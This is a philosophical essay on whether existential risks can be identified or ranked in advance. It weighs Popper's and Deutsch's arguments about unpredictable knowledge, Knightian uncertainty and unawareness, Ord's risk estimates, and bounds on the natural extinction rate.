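# The argument that no existential risk can be identified in advance, and whether it is an appeal to ignorance

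## The argument and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual examples are asteroid impacts, pandemics, nuclear war and artificial intelligence. Over the past two decades, a growing number of researchers have tried to estimate how likely each one is, partly to decide which to work on first. Some thinkers object to this in principle. They argue that nobody can know which catastrophe, if any, will wipe out humanity, and that it may look nothing like the ones people worry about today. They conclude that anyone who singles out one danger as the most important is claiming knowledge that nobody has.

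Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Nobody can know in advance which existential catastrophe, if any, will happen.
2. Without that knowledge, nobody has a justified probability for any particular catastrophe.
3. Without justified probabilities, nobody is justified in putting one danger first.

Step 1 is a claim about the limits of knowledge, while steps 2 and 3 are claims about what a reasonable person may believe and do given those limits. Someone can accept step 1 and still reject steps 2 and 3.

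Critics have a standard reply to each step. They answer step 1 by saying that worrying about a danger requires only knowing that it could happen, just as a homeowner who buys fire insurance knows that houses burn. They answer step 2 by saying that evidence can fall well short of knowledge and still make one outcome more likely than another, which is all that a rough probability expresses. They answer step 3 by saying that people will spend money and effort on something in any case, so refusing to compare the dangers leaves the choice to habit or accident.

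*Refuting longtermism with Fermat's Last Theorem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains one of the plainest statements of steps 1 and 2. It separates "uncertainty", which a forecaster can build into a model, from "unknowability", which a forecaster cannot. In Russian roulette we know all the inputs, including roughly how often a pistol misfires. When we predict a discovery, we lack an input, the discovery itself, and we cannot say how big the gap is. The essay's example is the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who was close to giving up on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on the morning of 19 September 1994 when the missing idea came to him. Wiles was better placed than anyone to judge how near the proof was, and he judged badly. The essay then extends the point to every event that depends on what people will learn, including nuclear war and advanced AI. One example is weak support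 for such a broad claim. A reader also commented under the essay that things people thought unlikely happen all the time, as we should expect even if the probabilities they gave were good.

### Three conclusions

People take the argument to three different places, and the difference matters for judging it.

One possible conclusion is that no danger deserves concern. The three steps do not support this, because lacking a justification for putting a danger first does not justify ignoring it. Few people defend the conclusion openly, but opponents often interpret them as holding it. In a 2023 essay, the economist Tyler Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, took Cowen to be inferring safety from total uncertainty, though Cowen also supports work on making AI systems behave as intended.

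If the steps were sound, they would establish a more modest conclusion, that nobody can rank the dangers. This is awkward for more people than its defenders usually have in mind, because if nobody can say that AI is a greater danger than nuclear war, then nobody can say that it is a smaller one or that the two are equal. The Fermat essay runs into this problem. It includes nuclear war among the things whose probability nobody can know, but a reader pointed out that two weeks earlier its author had published a post describing the danger of nuclear war as "greater than it has ever been". The author replied that the earlier post had a co-author and that the phrase was a concession. The author still held that we should try to reduce the threat of nuclear war, because we have good explanations of how one could start, and that only the attempt to calculate its probability is wasted effort.

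The remaining conclusion is that effort should go to general protection, meaning measures such as food reserves or faster research that help against many dangers, including unforeseen ones. The physicist David Deutsch told the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that fundamental knowledge can protect us from things we do not yet know about. The conclusion depends on the extra premise that the recommended measures would help against whatever danger comes. Stored grain is useful after a volcanic winter but of little use against a pathogen that kills everyone it infects, so anyone who recommends storing it has already guessed what sort of danger to expect.

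### Existential risk, credence and expected value

The forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the term "existential risk", in this sense, to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom meant a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Both definitions include a permanent collapse of civilisation, even if people survive, but exclude a plague that kills a third of humanity and leaves the rest able to rebuild. Researchers usually classify such a plague as a "global catastrophic risk", a looser category which, as the review article *Extinction of the human species* notes, has no single precise definition.

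*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses "catastrophe" for the event and "risk" for the chance of it. Identifying a catastrophe in advance means saying what will happen, while identifying a risk means saying only that something has a real chance of happening, which can be true even if it never does. Step 1 is the claim that no one can identify a catastrophe in advance. Whether anyone can identify a risk is a separate question. Even Deutsch, who told Walker that probability estimates should not in general set priorities among existential risks, accepts that astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact from the asteroid belt.

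The exact definition of an existential catastrophe is still disputed. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the options, including whether to define it as a loss of potential or of expected value, and what kind of probabilities the definition should involve. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer expected value, but a person who accepts step 2 would struggle to say what an existential catastrophe is under that definition. The plainer definition at the start of this section lets both sides talk about the same thing.

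A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson use the example of a conservationist who is thinking of releasing a moth that may eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. If her credence that the moth will eat the cactus is 0.9, her credence that it will not must be 0.1, because the two must add up to 1. The usual argument for this rule treats a credence as the share of a bet's payout that a person would pay for the bet. Suppose her credences were 0.7 and 0.5 instead. She would pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the moth eats the cactus, and 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it does not. She would spend $1.20 and get back $1, whatever the moth does.

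The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the conservationist puts the value of eradicating the cactus at 100, the value of a failed release at −10 because of the wasted money, and the value of doing nothing at 0. Releasing the moth then has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−10) = 89, so she should release it. Many arguments for working on existential risks have the same form, with a small probability multiplied by an enormous loss. Step 2 is so important because the expected value can't be calculated without a probability.

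However, the betting argument does not refute step 2. It shows that credences should be consistent with one another, but as Steele and Stefánsson point out, a person who is extremely confident that the moon is made of green cheese can be consistent too. Someone who defends step 2 can therefore admit to having credences and deny that they are worth anything, as the Fermat essay's author did in reply to a reader. The reader offered a bet at 100 to 1, on whichever side the author liked, on whether a commercially viable nuclear fusion plant would be running by 2030, and asked whether the author would be indifferent between the sides. The author would bet in favour, but answered that the feeling behind this choice "says nothing about the actual state of the science", and that hours of research would change only the feeling. This is hard to believe, because if reading about fusion research changes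 which side someone would bet on, the obvious explanation is that the reading contained some information about fusion. It may not have been much, and the real disagreement over step 2 is about how much information is enough to justify a number.

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and unawareness

People who say that the future is "uncertain" can mean at least three things. To see the difference, imagine a company that makes dice.

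The dice company's customers face risk because nobody knows how the next throw will land, but everybody knows the six possible results and the probability of each. The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, held that the chance of a six is "really" one in six, however any particular series of throws turns out. Knight also counted as risk cases where the probability comes from records. An insurer with figures for many similar buildings can set a sensible premium for the dice factory, even though no one would claim that the factory has some definite chance of burning down today.

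Now suppose the owner is considering whether to double the size of the factory. The investment could pay off well, break even or ruin the company. The owner can list these outcomes but has no table to consult for their probabilities. Knight used almost the same example, a manufacturer deciding on a large expansion, and thought the decision so unlike any other that there were too few similar cases to calculate a probability from. This is called Knightian uncertainty, where the possible outcomes are known but no probabilities for them are available.

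Finally, suppose that twenty years from now somebody invents something that makes people lose interest in dice, and that nobody today has thought of it. The owner cannot put the chance of this invention at 1% or at 10%, because the idea has never occurred to the owner. This is unawareness, where some possible outcomes have not occurred to anyone making the decision. Steele and Stefánsson, who call it "limited awareness", give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904 when imported coal seemed to some a workable alternative. Coal's effect on the climate played no part in the decision, although it now looks like one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower. Knight noticed this category too, and described events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

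Knightian uncertainty does not settle step 3 on Knight's own account, though defenders of the argument sometimes appeal to it as if it did. Knight insisted that a business owner facing such uncertainty still forms an estimate, judges how far to trust it, and acts on both. Knight even held that when a person faces a single decision in isolation, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. Knight thought truly isolated decisions were very rare, except those that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. Decisions about human extinction fit that exception as well as any.

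### Two readings of "unknown"

"We do not know which danger will happen" can mean that we have a complete list of dangers but cannot tell which one will happen. It can also mean that the danger that happens may be on nobody's list.

Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, use roulette to explain the difference. An American wheel has a pocket marked 00 and a European wheel does not. A gambler who knows the American wheel cannot say where the ball will land but knows every possible result. A gambler who has only heard of European wheels and sits down at an American table has an incomplete list of results without knowing it. A third gambler knows about both kinds but wrongly believes that this wheel is European, and so rules out 00. Black swans are an example of this last case. Europeans had thought of them but treated them as a byword for the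 impossible until a Dutch expedition found some in Western Australia in the late 17th century. Surprises of this kind call for more caution about the word "impossible", which is easier to ask for than more imagination.

Whether a danger counts as identified also depends on who is supposed to have identified it. Scientists had worked out in the 19th century that human activity could warm the planet, so somebody had identified climate change by 1904, though the people planning Iceland's power supply had not. Dangers that nobody has thought of are much rarer than dangers that the people in charge have not thought of.

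Much of the classic writing on uncertainty concerns questions whose possible answers can all be listed. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes named several matters about which "we simply do not know", and Faulkner and colleagues observe that most of them leave little room for unimagined results. The price of copper in twenty years will be some number, and a European war will either come or not. The clearest exception is the position of private wealth-holders in 1970, which could involve things no one in 1937 had imagined. Questions about existential risk come in both kinds. "Will there be an existential catastrophe this century?" has two possible answers, even if causes we have never thought of affect which is true. "What will cause it?" is as open as the question about wealth.

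The argument often shifts from one reading to the other. If the list is complete, step 1 is plainly true but step 2 does not follow from it, because not knowing how a die will land is compatible with knowing that each face has a probability of one in six. If the list may be incomplete, step 2 becomes more plausible, at least for the missing items. It can then be hard to assign probabilities to the listed items too. A reader of the Fermat essay argued that if one of four possible futures is "the unknowable future", and we cannot give it a probability, then it seems we cannot give probabilities to the other three either, since all four have to add up to 1. The essay's author agreed enthusiastically.

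This is a serious problem for anyone estimating what share of all existential risk comes from pandemics, or dividing up any other total. But not every probability is a share of a total. The chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth in the next thousand years depends on what is in orbit and on whether people learn to deflect asteroids, and it does not fall when somebody thinks of a new existential risk. Unawareness undermines the claim that a particular danger is the greatest of all, because the greatest may be one that nobody has thought of. It weakens much less the claim that one known danger is greater than another, which is the comparison a government needs when choosing between an asteroid survey and a vaccine programme.

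## Can a danger be known before the knowledge that creates it?

Many dangers on today's lists depend on discoveries. In 1850 nobody could have warned of nuclear war, because nobody knew that atoms had parts and could be split. Likewise, nobody today can describe a weapon that relies on undiscovered physics. The philosopher Karl Popper built an argument on this observation, and his argument is the best support for step 1.

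### Popper's argument

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that there are laws of historical development from which a social scientist can foretell the next stage of history. His main example was Marxism, with its forecast that socialism would replace capitalism. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, where Popper says that his earlier work had shown only that historicism was a poor method. He now claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons", as follows:

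- The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
- Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
- Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
- Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for prediction.
- Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

The premise that knowledge influences history is hard to deny, and Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept it. The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's reason for this premise is that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If somebody in 1957 had clearly described how the internet would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957, and nobody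 could have discovered it later.

Popper admitted that this short version was not a proof, but said he had a proof elsewhere, which he eventually published in *The Open Universe* (1982). It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine could predict today what it will work out tomorrow only by doing tomorrow's work today. A faster machine observing from outside might be able to predict those results, but humanity has no such outside observer.

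Popper also wrote that the argument does not refute every kind of social prediction, and that an economist can still predict what will happen under certain conditions. The argument applies to historical developments only as far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. Some admirers have read it much more broadly. Routledge, the book's publisher, quotes the journalist Samuel Brittan as saying that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

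The Mises Institute explains the difference with two sentence forms. Popper approved of predictions of the form "if you want A, do B", which we can test by doing B, and condemned those of the form "A will happen". Many warnings about existential risk are conditional too. For example, "This asteroid will hit the Earth unless someone deflects it" leaves open what people will learn to do about asteroids. The researcher Peter Turchin's example of a prophecy, "Life on Earth will end in 2012", is unconditional.

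### How much does it rule out?

One objection is that Popper's logic proves less than he thought. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares him to a professor who tells a class that the exam will contain questions they cannot answer, because nobody can know an answer they do not know. The professor's reason is true, but a student who has studied hard may still know every answer. Similarly, if "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, nobody has any of it now. That does not show that people will gain such knowledge, or that it will change much.

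The article accepts that surprising discoveries will probably affect the course of history, because the past has been full of them. That is evidence rather than a logical proof, and Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, his best-known follower in this debate, refuse to rely on such evidence because both reject inference from past cases to future ones. They would instead have to explain why research keeps producing surprises, perhaps by arguing that every answer raises new questions. Either way, unpredictability becomes a matter of degree, since some fields produce more surprises than others and outcomes vary in how much they depend on them.

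People can also know that a certain kind of discovery is likely without knowing its content. As the Mises Wire article notes, people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. Similarly, it is much safer to forecast that doctors will have some new cancer treatment in ten years than to say which molecule it will use. Popper's argument applies to predicting the molecule but not obviously to the vaguer forecast, and a vague forecast can be enough to justify worrying.

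Nuclear weapons are a good test because they are the clearest case of new knowledge creating a danger. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a novel in 1913, after reading what physicists then knew about radioactivity. In 1933, the year after the discovery of the neutron, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that an element that released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction and give off enormous energy.

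Scientists did not discover that uranium nuclei split until the end of 1938. Five years earlier, Szilard knew what the missing discovery would have to do and what it would make possible, but not which element would do it or whether any would. So a defender of Popper who replies that Wells and Szilard already had the relevant discoveries, and were only foreseeing the engineering, is not quite right about Szilard. Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, thought it highly improbable that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. A few people therefore had a few decades' warning, though the leading experts of the time disagreed about whether to believe it, and a century earlier no one could have had any warning.

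This suggests that Popper's argument is weak over ten years and strong over several hundred, and that it has little force against dangers for which the knowledge already exists. Governments know how to build nuclear weapons and have built thousands of them. We can see that a war could be fought with them without predicting any discovery, although whether such a war would end humanity's prospects is a separate question. We still can't foresee what people will learn about preventing such a disaster or surviving it.

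### Prediction and prophecy

Deutsch turned Popper's point into a distinction between two kinds of forecast. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if the forecaster claims to know what nobody can yet know. A good explanation, in his sense, is hard to change while still accounting for what it is supposed to account for, and it need not be proved. Deutsch told Walker that predictions are conjectures like everything else, and that we prefer them because their rivals have failed under criticism.

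He gave Walker an example from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole or only frozen sea. Verne argued, correctly, that there had to be a continent, because there were far more icebergs in the south than in the north, and icebergs come from glaciers, which form on land. He explained something people had seen by something nobody had seen, rather than reasoning that explorers had found continents everywhere else.

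His example of the limits of forecasting is someone in 1900 trying to predict how the world would produce its energy over the next century. Physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that anyone could get useful energy from it, so the forecaster would have left out nuclear power. Even if the forecaster had known that nuclear power was coming, they might have concluded that the world would stop burning much coal and oil by the middle of the century, and that carbon dioxide would therefore not build up in the atmosphere. That would have been wrong too, because an environmental movement turned people against nuclear power. The forecaster would also have needed to know what people would later think about nuclear power, including any mistakes they would make.

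The same problem can affect predictions about things that seem purely physical. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars only if nobody moves it, and our descendants might learn how to and want to. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), Deutsch gives the example of champagne that researchers looking for alien life might keep for the day they find it. A physicist trying to predict when the cork will come out can measure the pressure in the bottle and the condition of the cork, but the most important factor is whether there is life on another planet. Once people can affect an outcome, almost anything in the universe might be relevant to predicting it.

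Deutsch concludes from this, in a passage Zender quotes, that no good explanation can predict the outcome, "or the probability of an outcome", when new knowledge will significantly affect what happens. If this is true, it supports step 2 as well as step 1. To apply it, though, someone has to judge which outcomes new knowledge will significantly affect, and Deutsch told Walker that this is unknowable as well. Yet in the same answer he said that it would take extreme changes in the human condition for people to affect Mars, but that, according to our best theories, human knowledge is affecting the atmosphere now and will affect it more in future. He concluded that we should work on the knowledge to make the atmosphere change in the way we want.

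That is a forecast about something that depends heavily on what people learn, and Deutsch thinks it is legitimate. He also praised Andrei Amalrik's essay *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, which gave reasons why the Soviet system could not last. Deutsch told Walker that critics had vilified the essay unfairly and that it was only five years out. (The Soviet Union was dissolved in 1991.) Few subjects seem more exposed to new ideas than the survival of a political system. If Amalrik was predicting and not prophesying, then a forecast about people and their ideas can be legitimate, and we have to judge it by the explanation behind it.

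Deutsch also accepts claims about what is possible. Walker reminded him of a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* about humans becoming immortal within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch answered that if he had said people would solve the problem within a certain number of years, that was a prophecy and he should not have made it. But he thought it was fine to say that nothing in known biology limits how long humans can live. By the same standard, someone may say that nothing in known biology prevents people from making a pathogen much worse than natural ones. Saying so identifies a risk, although the likelihood of such a pathogen remains unknown.

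### Deutsch on Ord's estimate

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He allows for the efforts people will make as the dangers grow, which depend on what they will learn. His estimate is therefore more vulnerable to Popper's argument than a warning about what will happen if nobody acts.

Walker asked Deutsch whether we should use estimates like this to help decide which existential risks to address. Deutsch answered, "Basically, absolutely not", but made an exception for probabilities that come from a good explanation, such as the chance of an impact from the asteroid belt. He said astronomers cannot estimate the chance of a hit by an object from the Oort cloud, the distant source of many comets, or from elsewhere in the galaxy. Deutsch said he had not finished Ord's book, but he thought much of it consisted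 of good arguments and proposals, and that people often attach unnecessary probabilities to arguments like these.

The exception for asteroids can extend to other dangers. By Deutsch's own reasoning about Mars, nobody can say whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, because people may learn to deflect it. The astronomers' figure must therefore be the chance of a hit if nobody intervenes, which is what a government needs to know when deciding whether to pay for a defence. We can ask the same kind of question about other dangers, such as how likely a laboratory is to release a dangerous pathogen if safety practices stay as they are. Deutsch could reply that the asteroid figure is based on celestial mechanics and the pathogen figure on nothing comparable. That may well be true, but the objection would then rest on the quality of the evidence rather than the unpredictability of knowledge.

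In practice, Deutsch does single out dangers. He told Walker there is a very good argument that we are doing too little about artificially caused pandemics. He also said we are going to be "kicking ourselves" if an object comes at us from an unexpected direction and we have no nuclear-powered spaceships to meet it, though he thinks nobody can estimate the probability of such an impact. In Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch calls worries about overpopulation fundamentally flawed and ranks geoengineering first among responses to climate change, protecting people from the effects second and cutting emissions third. So Deutsch believes that explanations can guide priorities without probabilities. This lets him reject Ord's number without accepting step 3. It is less clear how explanations alone would help someone with a fixed budget divide it between spaceships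 and pandemics.

He told Harris that because the future is unpredictable, nothing guarantees that civilisation or our species will survive. He called the fear that we might fail "very rational", because without it we would not do enough to prevent failure.

### Are such forecasts too pessimistic?

Deutsch also argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people who try to know the unknowable tend to be too pessimistic. A forecaster can see today's problems and solutions, but not solutions that nobody has found yet. A standard example is Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outgrow the food supply and could not have allowed for artificial fertiliser.

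If this is right, it seems that forecasters could correct for the bias. Someone who always underestimates journeys by ten minutes can leave ten minutes earlier. Similarly, a forecaster who knows about the bias can add "somebody finds a solution we have not thought of" to the list of outcomes, and raise its probability until there is no reason to expect the estimate to be wrong in one direction more than the other. It would then be inconsistent to still expect the future to turn out better than the estimate. It also seems odd to call an estimate biased if nobody can know what the right estimate would have been.

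Deutsch's defenders can answer that we can know the direction of a bias without knowing its size. If all I know about a clock is that it is slow, I still do not know the time. This is a fair answer when there is nothing to check the forecasts against. But if the evidence for the bias is a record of past forecasts that were too gloomy, we can use that record to estimate roughly how much too gloomy they were. Ord's figure already includes some allowance for what people will do to protect themselves, so a critic has to argue that the allowance is too small.

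A bigger problem is that new knowledge brings dangers as well as solutions, and forecasters can foresee neither. Zender repeats Deutsch's example of the physicist Albert Michelson, who announced in 1894 that the most important fundamental laws of physics had all been discovered. Relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear weapons followed within a few decades. Anyone who listed the ways humanity could destroy itself in 1894 would have left out nuclear weapons, and so would have been too optimistic. Deutsch's own forecaster of 1900 is also too optimistic about the climate after hearing about nuclear power.

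Deutsch also told Walker that people in the nineteenth century who speculated about the future were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it. He blamed twentieth-century pessimism on a change in the intellectual climate. This fits badly with the claim that pessimism comes from being unable to foresee future knowledge, because people in the nineteenth century could not foresee it either. His evidence better supports the view that such forecasts are unreliable in both directions.

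### Véliz's case against prediction

*Prophecy* (Véliz, 2026), by the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, is a broader attack on our reliance on predictions. Véliz argues that facts belong to the present and the past, so a statement about the future may be an estimate or a warning but can never be a fact. Martin Cohen replies in his review for The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. But even if Véliz is right, it makes little difference to existential risk, because an estimate can be useful without being a fact. Véliz says in McBrien, Véliz and Patja's *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (2026) that she looks at her weather app every day, although her argument implies that there is no fact about whether it will rain tomorrow.

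She also points out that forecasting systems learn from the past and that there are no databases about the future. In Véliz and Green's podcast conversation *Prophecy* (2026), she says nobody knows what the world will look like after another hundred years of climate change, because we have no data on it. Deutsch is at least as hostile to prophecy, but he treats the atmosphere as something we can predict. Véliz is thinking of extrapolation from data, while Deutsch is thinking of explanations, which can apply to conditions nobody has measured. They could both be right, since we can know that the planet will get warmer without knowing what societies will do about it.

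Véliz makes a point that is not in Popper's argument, that forecasts affect the people they are about. In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, her summary of the book, she writes that a weather forecast does not change the weather, whereas forecasts about society tend to be self-fulfilling. If a financial agency announces that a country is heading for trouble, investors leave and cause the trouble. The same could happen with war, since a government that believes an attack is inevitable may strike first. This problem would remain even if nobody discovered anything new.

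Forecasts can also prevent what they describe. Véliz gives the example of Muhammad Ali, who predicted that his 1971 fight with Joe Frazier would be no contest. The prediction made Frazier fight harder, and Frazier won. People who warn about existential risks hope for a reaction like Frazier's. Predictions about physical events can have this effect too. If astronomers announced that an asteroid was going to hit the Earth in forty years, the announcement would greatly affect whether it did.

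Véliz also says that predictions are often "power plays in disguise". She told Green that people use existential threat as a trump card, and that some philosophers have used it to argue for total surveillance. This is a good reason to ask who benefits when someone puts a particular danger first, but a self-serving forecast can still be correct. Véliz also told Green that we are very far from creating AI much smarter than humans. That is a forecast about discoveries too, and in the same conversation she said that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting where their field is going.

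Véliz's more practical worry is that forecasts can increase risk. If everyone relies on the same forecasts, everyone overlooks the same rare events, and people feel safer while becoming more exposed to them. She recommends preparing for the unexpected, though she told McBrien that people should also make predictions. A ranking of existential risks could create this false security if governments treated it as complete.

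## Dangers nobody has thought of yet

A ranking of existential risks can include only dangers that somebody has thought of. To judge how much such a list might leave out, Toby Ord imagines in *The Precipice* that someone had asked the scientific establishment in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. Ord thinks the scientists would have missed most of the risks in his book, especially those that people create. They would have left out nuclear weapons, because scientists discovered fission only in 1938, and engineered pandemics, because by Ord's dating scientists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s. The computer did not exist, and scientists did not seriously discuss artificial intelligence and its risks until the 1950s. The idea of human-made global warming dated from 1896, but it gained support only in the 1960s and wide recognition as a risk only in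 the 1980s.

Scientists in 1930 would also have missed some ancient dangers. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord points out that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and worked out only in 1980 that an impact could cause a mass extinction.

People can also identify a danger without knowing how it would kill them. The first nuclear weapons date from 1945, but scientists did not describe nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world. This now looks like the most likely way for nuclear war to end humanity, and some of the mechanisms people feared before it was described now seem much less threatening. Ord thinks they were still right to worry that nuclear war might end humanity.

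### What the examples can settle

People foresaw other dangers early, at least in part. Leo Szilard saw what a chain reaction could do five years before anyone discovered fission. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about five or six degrees. However, he expected the warming to take a very long time and later wrote that it would improve the climate of cold countries, so he had identified the mechanism but not the danger. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* had made machines that destroy humanity a familiar idea by 1930, though a committee of scientists would have been unlikely to list them as a danger.

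The 1930 list also looks better if its entries are broad. The First World War and the 1918 influenza were recent, so the scientists would probably have named pandemics and war, which includes nuclear war. Broad entries are less useful, though. Someone worried about war in general might have supported the League of Nations but would have had no reason to keep track of uranium.

A single example is enough to refute the claim that such lists are complete, if the danger was overlooked, or the claim that foresight is impossible, if the danger was described in advance. But such examples don't show how often foresight succeeds. We remember Szilard because he was right, and to estimate a success rate we would also need the forecasts that proved wrong. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, feared that the first atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans.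 We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom, in *Existential risks* (2002), counts it as an existential risk at the time, because he judges risk by what people have reason to believe when they decide. By that standard, a reasonable list can include dangers that were never real and omit some that were.

### How large is the catch-all?

The usual remedy for an incomplete list is a catch-all entry for everything not listed. In his 1996 book *The End of the World*, the philosopher John Leslie warned of a severe risk from "something-we-know-not-what" and compared it to the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer, but nobody expected a hole at the South Pole, so the hole was a surprise within a known category. Bostrom's 2002 paper also includes a catch-all,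 on the grounds that it would be foolish to be confident that we have imagined every significant risk.

Neither of them said how large the entry should be, but Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human-made risks in the next hundred years at 1 in 30. That is about 33 times the 0.1% that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong had given for "unknown consequences" in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, their 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* notes, Ord asks readers to trust his numbers only to the right order of magnitude, but these two estimates differ by more than one order of magnitude.

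It is also in the wrong direction, because Pamlin and Armstrong's category is broader and includes dangers that people have thought of and find ridiculous. Vice lists some of the report's examples, such as a video game so addictive that players die rather than pause it, animals that experimenters make more intelligent than humans, and deadly aliens. Pamlin and Armstrong argue that such risks add up even if each is extremely unlikely. A thousand separate dangers, each with a one-in-a-million chance, would come to about 0.1%. But nobody has counted them, so the total depends on a guess at their number.

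Pamlin and Armstrong roughly agree with Ord about how unknown risks compare with nuclear war, so much of their disagreement is about how dangerous the century is overall. Pamlin and Armstrong rate unknown consequences 20 times as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe, and Ord rates unforeseen risks about 33 times as likely.

When Robert Wiblin asked Ord how he arrived at 1 in 30, Ord said it was "very unclear". His reasons for not going lower were that we discovered so many of the largest risks recently, and that people 50 or 100 years ago would have found them very difficult to predict. He was less sure why the figure should not be higher, but one reason he gave was that humanity may get better at reducing risks of all kinds within the century. Wiblin suggested another, that AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons already cover computing, the life sciences and physics, which leaves few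 fields for a surprise to come from. This is not very reassuring, since someone in 1930 could have listed physics and biology without having any idea of the bomb.

We also can't tell from the past century which estimate is better. Our chance of surviving unforeseen dangers in that time was about 97% if they had a 1 in 30 chance of destroying us, and 99.9% if they had a 0.1% chance, so our survival is unsurprising either way. It counts against a much higher figure, such as 90%, but nobody proposed one that high. The history supports allowing for unforeseen dangers but gives little guidance on how much risk to assign them.

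### Are newer dangers worse?

The writer Michael Dickens has argued that unforeseen risks may be worse than those already identified. In Ord's estimates, natural risks are the smallest, risks that arrived in the twentieth century are larger, and risks from technologies still in development are the largest. If the trend continues, technologies that nobody has imagined will bring greater dangers still. We might also already be able to destroy ourselves in a way nobody has noticed, as was the case with nuclear winter between 1945 and 1982. Dickens finds the argument compelling but is no more than 50% confident in it. *Extinction of the human species* supports the milder claim that further breakthroughs will probably make more devastating weapons possible.

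Dickens considers several objections. One is that superintelligent AI would determine who controls the future, which an unknown technology might not. Another is that the known categories may already cover everything. Dickens tried to test this by listing every way humanity could end, including a worldwide loss of the desire to reproduce. He gave up after about a dozen because there were too many categories to list and they were too vague to estimate. A third objection is that people may be better at preventing catastrophes by the time the new technologies arrive. Dickens accepts this, but points out that it could depend on people taking unknown risks seriously now.

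The most direct objection to the trend is that new dangers may only look worse than old ones. We have had a long time to learn that asteroids rarely hit us, and we lower our estimate of the risk with each century that passes without a major impact. We have no such record for a technology that does not exist yet. If people in 2070 have lived with several such technologies for decades without a catastrophe, they may reasonably worry less about the next one, but that would not mean we were foolish to worry now. Dickens replies that some recent dangers have a troubling record of their own, and cites the times the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war.

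Two further problems seem more serious. The points on the trend line are Ord's own judgments, so the trend can't be independent evidence for his judgment about unforeseen risks. The trend also depends on when a danger came into existence, not on when people discovered it. Scientists recognised the danger from asteroids 35 years after the first atomic bombs and discovered gamma-ray bursts, intense flashes of radiation from distant stars, during the Cold War. Ord ranks both among the smallest risks. Discovering a natural danger is therefore no reason for alarm, though creating a new danger may be.

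### A limit on the total

For natural dangers we can do better, because their total has an upper limit that we can calculate without listing them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. Suppose that natural causes of every kind, known and unknown, together give humanity the same small chance μ of extinction each year. The chance of surviving for t years is then

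e^(−μt)

If the yearly extinction rate μ were 1 in 14,000, then μt would be 200,000 ÷ 14,000, or about 14.3, and our chance of surviving this long would be below one in a million. Since we have survived, the true rate is almost certainly lower. If μ were 1 in 87,000, our chance of surviving would be about one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers this second limit tenfold, to 1 in 870,000.

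These calculations give the probability that we would have survived this long at each rate of natural extinction, which is different from the probability of the rate itself. Someone who was already almost certain that natural risk is very high could remain convinced despite them, but such certainty seems hard to justify.

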